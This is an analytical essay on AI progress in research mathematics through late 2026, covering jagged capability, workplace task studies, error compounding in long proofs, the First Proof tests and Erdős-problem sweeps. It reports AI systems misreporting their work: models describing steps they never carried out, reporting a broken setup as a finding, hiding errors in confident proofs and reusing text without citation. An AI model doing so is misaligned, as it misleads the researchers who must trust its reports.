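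Litt's claim is weaker than AGI-completeness, which holds that a mathematician needs every human ability. He argued that a few obstacles block many jobs, so a system that overcame them in one field should overcome them in others at about the same time. People can test his claim, unlike the stronger one, without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

Litt also described models' mathematical ability as uneven. He said they were already better than he was at proving inequalities. In algebraic geometry, his impression was that they mostly looked for a close match in the literature and added one or two steps. Researchers call this unevenness jagged capability, meaning that a system is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find easier. Litt thought the jaggedness in mathematics was the same as everywhere else.

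An online debate from before AI had beaten the Go champion raised many of the same points. One view was that any system that could efficiently find short, ingenious proofs must have something like a mathematician's understanding. A participant who found this plausible could still imagine a machine that reasoned perfectly about concepts but could not apply that reasoning to the physical world. The same participant suggested that the hard part of programming might be working out what program to write, whereas a theorem is usually easy to state even when nobody knows how to prove it. If so, general mathematical ability could arrive well before AGI.

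The Manifold question *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* lets people bet on this possibility. It resolves to yes if AI can solve any problem that fits on a page and that a team of Fields medalists could solve. The AI does not have to choose the problems. Manifold cancels the bets if AGI, defined here as software that can do essentially all remote work, comes first. The question's author considered this kind of mathematics AGI-complete until recently, and thought the same about explaining jokes until 2022.

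In October 2025 traders put the chance at 19%, which is hard to interpret because a trader should have bet no either if they expected slow progress in mathematics or if they believed in AGI-completeness, since on that view superhuman mathematics cannot exist without AGI. When another user complained that the goalposts for AGI kept moving, the author replied that people were looking for the simplest achievement that would guarantee AGI and kept finding that their candidates didn't guarantee it.

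### Models at ordinary research work

Several groups have since measured how AI does at work other than mathematics. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against rubrics listing what Epoch AI expects of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

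Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why this doesn't put AI two thirds of the way to doing the job. The models may have been collecting the easier points on each rubric, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. People make this kind of mistake too, but a competent researcher who saw a fifth of the data missing would suspect the setup first.

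In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to grade itself would not have fixed these problems.

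The next day, OpenAI published data on its own staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The agents worked without help, but researchers chose which tasks to delegate. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction, since staff who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

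Agents' success rates varied greatly with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 35% for launching runs, 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

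Agents look less capable when they must succeed most of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a person would need. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from a well-known benchmark had implied figures 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster.

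Two other tests used longer assignments. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, written by the index's developers, defines the score as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), the index has 240 projects, which took people 29 hours on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the November ranking with 41.3%. In the other test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the specialists who supplied the problems, and that 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most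 often because the systems described steps they had not carried out. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

### The same model on both sides

During the months in which the models produced these results, AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the comparison is not quite fair. The strongest proofs came from models that the companies had not released, and Epoch AI tested public ones. A cleaner way to measure jaggedness is to follow a single public model. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has results on both sides:

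| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | 98% |
| First Proof, ten unpublished research problems | 7 solved, one request each |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzle environments, standard setup | 62.7% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, October | 65% of rubric points, no task up to standard |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% of projects |

The percentages measure different things, so only the broad pattern matters. The puzzle result also depends on how the testers ran the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the neutral version. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the model, he suggested that people might one day date the start of AGI to about then. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, replied that even a perfect score would not prove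 AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-endedness of the real world.

Standard benchmarks show much less of this unevenness than real work does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch AI's index, Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's two scores are close, yet the same company's agents fail at three quarters of the serving code its researchers ask for.

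The strict claim that proving theorems is AGI-complete is false. Machines have proved results that defeated the best mathematicians for generations, while the best systems measured on office work still fall short of a competent employee. The unreleased model behind the Riemann proof might do better on Epoch AI's tasks. But OpenAI, whose staff can use unreleased models, reports that agents there still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

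### Why proofs came first

So far, the AI systems best at mathematics have had very broad training, though mathematical skill evidently doesn't guarantee competence elsewhere. The models that prove theorems also write business plans and fix software, and Google DeepMind's nine Erdős results turned out not to need its specialized prover. This weakens the idea that mathematics can be separated from general intelligence as chess was. People once thought grandmaster chess would require general intelligence, but it turned out to need a fast search and a good way of scoring positions, and Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

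A narrower explanation is that only theorem proving was separable from general reasoning, because it mostly escapes only one item on Litt's list, unclear rewards. Most jobs lack a clear reward, but a proof checker supplies an exact one. It also makes a low success rate tolerable by rejecting failed proofs automatically. An agent that succeeds on 25% of its attempts, OpenAI's figure for serving code, could therefore be a formidable mathematician. In an office, somebody would have to read all the agent's plausible failures to find the good work, and might well prefer to do the job alone.

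This explains a lot, but OpenAI's breakdown doesn't fit it neatly. Programmers can test code automatically, yet code for serving models had the lowest success rate, while communication, which no program can grade, reached 69%. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the comparison is rough. The freelance projects suggest that consistency may matter, since AI models did worst where many files had to agree with one another, as in a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. Lean checks this kind of agreement across a long formal proof, and few professions outside mathematics have a comparable tool.

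On this explanation, the rest of a mathematician's work, including posing problems and forming concepts, could still be as hard as general reasoning. The distinction between proving results and asking questions predates the Riemann proof. Szegedy drew it in 2019, and it also appears in the rules of the Manifold question. The weaknesses found in the work studies are also mostly in tasks that don't involve proof. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second a children's game, and Claude noticed neither problem. It also wrote an economics paper that Mollick judged better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

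Some of the difficulty is more basic than taste. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The participant in the old debate had something close to this in mind, since a theorem already states what has to be proved.

The remaining possibility is that mathematics simply came first and other work will follow. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance work. Its top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, doubling about every three months. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would pass 100%. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and improved by a larger proportion on longer tasks. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its test because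 Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

Models are also gaining skill in areas where nobody would expect proofs to help. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists among the model's reported achievements two solved problems in theoretical physics, which is close to mathematics, and control of physical robots on tasks that Anthropic had not trained it to do, which is not. These results don't show that training on mathematics caused the improvement, which is what Bubeck would predict. Companies train these models on many things at once, and nobody has published an experiment that separates the causes by comparing two models of this size that differ only in whether they were trained on mathematics.

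A delay between progress in mathematics and in general reasoning seems to best explain the trend, and mathematics probably came first because its answers can be checked. Together these explanations imply that the gap will close unevenly. The length of the delay is least certain for work that lasts for months and has no checker, because the trends don't yet cover it. The freelance index leaves out projects that long, and OpenAI's published breakdown stops at eight hours. The Epoch AI scores are also a reason for patience, since OpenAI's best model averaged 65% in October and its successor averaged the same in November.

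### The Riemann proof as a warning

These readings matter most in the dispute over what the Riemann proof implies about AI in general. Understanding AI quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to under 5% and weapons need about 90%, but most of the work of enrichment comes early. Yudkowsky's point is that little work may remain before AI becomes dangerously advanced, not that the proof itself is dangerous.

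Understanding AI counters that the skill may not spread far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Judging by the evidence from office work, that is a fair description of late 2026, though perhaps not of 2028. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who reads the proof as an early warning and so expects a delay between mathematics and everything else. The proof would be a false alarm only if that delay were very long.

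Yudkowsky's argument is weaker on why people chose this problem in the first place. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. That AI is already far beyond human ability, and the hypothesis serves as an example of a harmless-sounding goal. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks and far less hardware. If people expected the proof to require a superintelligence mainly because the problem was famous and old, then their having named it in advance is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. The same mistaken ranking of problems misled the forecasters on Metaculus.

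A system can also be dangerous without being good at everything. Understanding AI notes that the mathematics in such a proof resembles the optimization used to build better models, so strength in a few abstract fields might be enough to speed up AI research. Naam summarizes the public evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration a year later. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

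OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But iXBT reports that specialists in the first stage of training developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had contributed important insights. Another believed he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but was not at all sure this would last.

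## How reliable long chains of reasoning are

Consistency was one of the obstacles on Litt's list, and it is unusually easy to quantify in mathematics. Suppose a system gets each step wrong with probability e, and its errors are independent. A chain of n steps is then sound with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-step chain is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step chain about once in 23,000 tries.

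Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized this argument in 2023. Each fragment of text that a language model writes carries some risk of taking the answer outside the acceptable range. LeCun assumed that the model could not recover once this happened, so long answers would almost always fail. He thought only a major redesign could fix this. The trader who doubted that a model could write 25 flawless pages for the *Annals of Mathematics* made much the same argument.

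### Checking every step

Long chains become much more reliable if a perfect checker examines each step before the system goes on and the system may try each step up to k times. A step then fails only if all k tries are wrong, which has probability eᵏ, so the chain succeeds with probability (1 − eᵏ)ⁿ. With four tries per step, even a system that gets 10% of its steps wrong has only a 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, chance of failing a step, and it completes a chain of 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Without the checker, its chance of completing the chain would be less than one in 10⁴⁵. Most steps succeed on the first try, so the whole chain takes only about 1,100 tries.

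| Per-step error rate | 100 steps, unchecked | 1,000 steps, unchecked | 1,000 steps, perfect checker, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero | 90% |
| 30% | practically zero | practically zero | 0.03% |

At a 30% error rate four tries are too few, but eight bring the chance back up to 94%.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that a system built on a language model can complete a very long chain of steps without a mistake. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every move correctly. They asked a cheap model for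 one move at a time, collected several answers for each move, and accepted an answer once it led the others by a set number of votes. Voting could replace a checker because each step was very simple and the instructions already contained the strategy, so the model's rare mistakes seldom agreed. In research mathematics, the steps are not that simple and the strategy is not given in advance.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

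The retry calculation depends heavily on the quality of the checker. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong steps, a system with the same 10% error rate and unlimited retries ends up with about 1.1% of its accepted steps wrong, and a chain of 1,000 steps is again almost certain to fail. For a 90% chance that the whole chain is correct, the checker can accept only about one wrong step in a thousand. Lean easily meets that standard, but a person or language model reading a written proof usually doesn't.

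Retries also help only if a new try has a fresh chance of success. If a system cannot do one step in every thousand, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no such step, and no number of retries will raise that. The repeated attempts on the Erdős conjectures suggest that many real failures happen this way. But a theorem can have many proofs, so a prover can look for one that avoids the step it cannot do.

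In other respects the unchecked formula is too pessimistic. Models that reason at length before answering often notice a mistake and go back, contrary to LeCun's assumption that an answer never recovers. Many mistakes in finished proofs are harmless, and a specialist can repair them in minutes. A proof also has no fixed number of steps. One mathematician might count 50 in an argument that Lean breaks into 5,000, so researchers can't measure e directly for written mathematics, only how often whole answers are right.

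### From failed puzzles to perfect Olympiad scores

Early measurements seemed to support the compounding argument. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested newer reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. Giving the models the algorithm hardly helped.

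Alex Lawsen argued in a rebuttal that the test itself caused part of the collapse. Some of the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models could produce, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves, they did well. The model's per-step error rate hardly matters in that case, because the computer executes the steps.

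Proofs were a harder test because no short program could replace the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 US Olympiad within hours of the problems' release and had experts grade the full written proofs. One model earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%, though the models claimed to have solved the problems. Models asked to grade the same proofs gave scores up to 20 times too high.

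Four months later, the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that won Olympiad gold each earned full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems on that year's International Olympiad, AFP reported. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV. Researchers can no longer learn much from the contest about how reliable the best systems are, except that they can sustain a few pages of argument at this level.

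Researchers outside mathematics have tried to measure the length directly. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 50 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord then noticed that a constant risk of failure per minute would explain much of the data. Under that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on 50-minute tasks would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 43 seconds.

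METR estimated that the 80% length was roughly a fifth of the 50% length, which is shorter than a constant risk of failure would imply. Models therefore fail on some short tasks more often than expected, so length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Research-level mathematics tests show this more clearly.

### First Proof's three rounds

First Proof began as an experiment by eleven mathematicians to test how well AI could do research mathematics without an expert's help. *First Proof* (2026) limits the test to what it calls the most well-specified stage of research, when the question and framework are settled and only the proof is missing. The organizers chose ten lemmas, each with a proof of at most five pages, from papers they had written but not yet released. They published the lemmas on February 5, 2026, and gave companies and anyone else about a week to attempt them.

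The organizers had first tried the best public models, which confidently produced proofs of all ten lemmas, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Only two of the proofs were correct. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that amateurs and mathematicians who connected several models so that they could criticize one another's work solved only one more. An unreleased OpenAI model produced five proofs that appeared to be correct, and Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, produced six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Each system solved several lemmas that the other could not, and together they solved as many as eight, at least partially.

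These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of the company's proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon pointed to a possible gap in one of them. He described the work as a one-week sprint whose method "leaves a lot to be desired", and experts had given the model feedback during it. Google's team reported no human intervention, a claim nobody outside the company could confirm. The organizers did no formal grading.

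For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves, giving each one ten unpublished problems, 24 hours and no further help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from universities. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times, divides up the problem and checks the work. Thirty specialists graded the systems' 39 answers without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two specialists read each answer.

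The graders rated an answer as needing only minor revisions if they were so confident a competent specialist could fix its errors that nobody would need to review the fix. Anything worse meant major revisions or rejection. By this standard, at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. For two more, the best answer had a promising approach but needed serious repair. On the last, a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT, no system made real progress.

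The mathematicians who wrote the problems had estimated how hard they were, so the results can be compared with human effort. Guth's had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. A problem about random equations had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the graders. So the time people needed was a poor guide to whether a machine would fail. Three systems also solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting its author's earlier proof of a similar result. He had guessed that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

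The selection makes the test harder than a random sample of lemmas. Before including a problem, the organizers gave it to several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the ten. But all the problems had proofs of at most eight pages, and the people who proposed them already knew that the statements were true or what the answers were, which a mathematician working on an open problem does not know.

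### Error rates in autumn 2026

The third batch, graded in October, gives the most recent error rates for written proofs that no program has checked. It was the first to penalize wrong answers more heavily than blanks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct answers for all five systems, counting an answer as correct if its average score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies the models behind the systems.

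| System | Models it calls | Correct | Not correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | several, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one request per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A single answer from one of the strongest public models was wrong about 30% of the time. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

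More elaborate systems can reduce the error rate, but not reliably. ProofCouncil cost about fifty times as much as plain requests to Astra and solved two more problems, while MerLean, which also relied on Astra, solved three fewer than the plain requests did. Siege declined half the problems, which kept its score from falling, but two of the five answers it submitted were still not correct. A system that declined the problems it couldn't solve would be much more useful to mathematicians with limited time for reading, but Siege did this only in part in this test.

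Progress between batches was fast. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, up from seven in June, and the OpenAI model solved seven, up from five. Meanwhile, the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from eight pages to twelve. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. The comparison is still informative because the organizers intended each batch to be not easily solved by the public models of its time.

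A long proof may be no riskier than a short one with the same number of hard steps, because a proof's difficulty seems to lie in a few places. Errors in the First Proof answers were not spread evenly over the pages. The graders of the second batch repeatedly found that AI systems worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". If the risk of error instead grew steadily with length, a system that was right on 70% of 12-page proofs would be right on 48% of 25-page proofs and 3% of 120-page proofs.

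Terence Tao, who helped build one of the harnesses, described the same weakness by contrasting climbing with jumping in an interview for Johnson (2026), *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. He compared human experts to mountain climbers, who patiently scout the terrain and find intermediate points on the way up. A proof that skips its hardest step is like a jump that falls short, with nothing to hold on to.

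### What wrong proofs look like

The errors are hard to find partly because models write in a confident tone throughout. Howlett reports that they cite a published theorem and overstate what it proves, or bury the crucial mistake in a long, tedious calculation where a tired reader is likely to miss it. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors," Litt told Howlett, adding that the models "are not very honest". The Fields medalist Martin Hairer made a similar complaint to Johnson and said that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that a model's proof is right.

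Hairer's complaint describes a practical problem, because readers of human proofs rely on clues about where to look for errors. An unsure student writes vaguely, for example, and a mathematician who knows the field rarely misstates its main theorems. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician and one of First Proof's organizers, found in the first round that models made mistakes no person familiar with the vocabulary would make, so a grader who relies on the usual clues will look for errors in the wrong places.

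Citations were a weakness in every round. In the second batch, several answers to the Möbius problem reused the author's terminology and even his labels for points, in places line by line, without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism if a person had done it. By October the models cited much better, but graders still judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Inadequate citations make even a correct proof harder to check, because the reader can't easily find out which parts somebody has already verified.

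Adding model graders reduces the number of bad proofs but introduces new failures. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one attempt by a system of several models to answer an open question about the best possible value of a constant. The prover produced two false claims: that the problem was solved, with the answer 3/5, and that a known limit of 2/3 was not the best possible. Two graders, built on Gemini and GPT, found real flaws. The third, built on Claude, had crashed, and the software recorded the crash as a rejection. This did no harm here, but it made the record look as if all three graders had judged the mathematics wrong, and the same fault could cause the system to reject a correct proof.

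Litt's sharpest complaint was about the quantity of output. He told Howlett that the models in the first round had solved perhaps eight problems between them but had "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In the second round, the systems wrote all 39 answers in a day. Thirty specialists graded them at a two-day meeting, which is about one and a half expert-days per answer, and few fields can spare that much expert time.

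### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* is one of the few studies that count wrong answers on real open problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia from December 2 to 9, 2025, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Eight of the sweep's 13 solutions were already in the literature, but the failed answers are much more informative.

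Aletheia includes a grader, a language model that reads each answer and tries to find faults in it. It passed 212 of the 700. People then read these, and could definitely mark 200 as right or wrong:

| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but beside the point of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

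Based on the first row, the grader passed roughly 22% of the wrong answers, even if every answer it rejected was wrong. In a long chain of steps, or in a large search where correct proofs are rare, a grader that weak would let through too many errors for the results to be reliable.

The compounding formula leaves out the kind of failure seen in the 50 answers in the middle row. Every step was valid, but Aletheia had interpreted the problem in an unintended way that often made it trivial. In many cases a technical term had two accepted meanings, such as two operations both called convolution, and Aletheia picked the one Erdős had not meant. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to the model. In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition. One problem matched his paper word for word, but outside experts recognized that he had intended a different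 question. Lean would have accepted all of these proofs if someone had formalized the problems as Aletheia had interpreted them.

Most of the human effort went into finding out whether an answer was new. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions but ended with five, three of which settled only part of a problem. A 1981 paper had answered another of the 13 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing it was an Erdős problem. The researchers judged that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them.

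Tao has complained that the field announces its successes and not its failures, and Feng and colleagues say they emphasized these figures on his advice. They add that claims about AI speeding up science usually rest on the cases where it worked, and leave out the time people spent checking wrong answers, looking for subtle errors and searching the literature. The figures describe a system from December 2025, and the error rates in First Proof have fallen since. But the figures are still the fullest public account of how much wrong material a large sweep in ordinary language produces, because companies have published nothing as detailed about later sweeps.

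### One answer and thousands of attempts

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, reports two measures of reliability that can differ widely for the same system. Single-run acceptance is the share of problems on which one attempt passes, and multi-run coverage is the share on which at least one of several attempts passes. A system with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would average 30% on the first measure and, with ten independent attempts per problem, about 97% on the second. The second measure is meaningful only if the grader is trustworthy. In *TCSAlgBench*, three runs of GPT-5.5 grade each proof, and at least two must approve it.

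A model's error rate on a single attempt matters to a mathematician who asks it one question. It doesn't affect the truth of a published result that a proof checker has accepted, because a checked proof is just as valid if 10,000 attempts failed before it. A model that gets 30% of short written proofs wrong can therefore be part of a system that publishes correct proofs thousands of steps long.

Adamczewski and Bloom built their test of hard Erdős conjectures around a proof checker, partly because, as Epoch AI explains, checking written proofs is extremely labor intensive. In the main round, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts ran out of money without a verified answer, and no expert had to read a false proof. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team had to work through Aletheia's 137 flawed answers.

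When a company publishes only its model's successes, readers can't work out the success rate, even if every published result is correct. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000, according to Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Noam Brown said at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Readers can therefore trust the ten proofs but can't tell whether the model solves half of such problems or one in fifty.

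About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's much larger October release came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the other results might contain errors. The sign error behind the three retractions invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Errors can compound across papers as well as within them, so a model that builds on its own unchecked results can spread an error quickly.

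OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Together with the three withdrawals, that is a little over 2% of the release. This figure counts only the faults that people had found, and most of the manuscripts had had few careful readers, so it should not be treated as the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would make it possible to calculate the model's success rate.

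A Lean proof verifies only the argument it formalizes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came as a paper and a Lean proof, and in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed only one of them, and the proof in the paper is only as reliable as any other written proof.

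On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of the Millennium problem of that name. The proof runs to 1,147 pages and is the longest unchecked argument so far. If it had errors at Astra's October rate, spread evenly over its pages, the chance that it is entirely correct would be less than one in a hundred trillion. That figure is not a realistic estimate, because the unreleased model may have checked its own work many times and because errors cluster in the hard steps. But a proof this long could still contain many hard steps. The five physicists whom OpenAI asked to decide what to do with the proof have kept it private and say that before releasing it they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

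## The open problems solved in 2026 and what people contributed

A proof checker checks a proof the same way whoever found it, so the checked results of 2026 do not show how much of the work machines did. That depends on who picked the problem and the approach, and who found the hard steps. The five best-known cases differ widely on all three, and human help did not steadily decline during the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved much more guidance from a mathematician than the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May.

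### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with smaller spacing does better. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, the distance √65 occurs in 16 directions, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid is shrunk so that √65 becomes 1, every point well inside it has 16 neighbors at distance 1, which makes about 8n pairs. Numbers with more such decompositions give more pairs but need a larger grid. With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, which is only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most specialists agreed.

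OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had refuted the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof did not specify δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that 0.014 works. With that value, the bound exceeds the plain grid's 2n pairs only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have found these arrangements by drawing points.

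The rescaled grid has many pairs of points at distance 1 because of the properties of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. It shows that suitable systems exist using infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which are tools from algebraic number theory. Number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had expected them to matter for points in the plane.

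OpenAI was running the model on a collection of Erdős problems to test whether it could contribute to research. It was a general-purpose model, and nobody had trained it specially for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. People also supplied the question but, by the company's account, none of the approach, so the proof counts as autonomous. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

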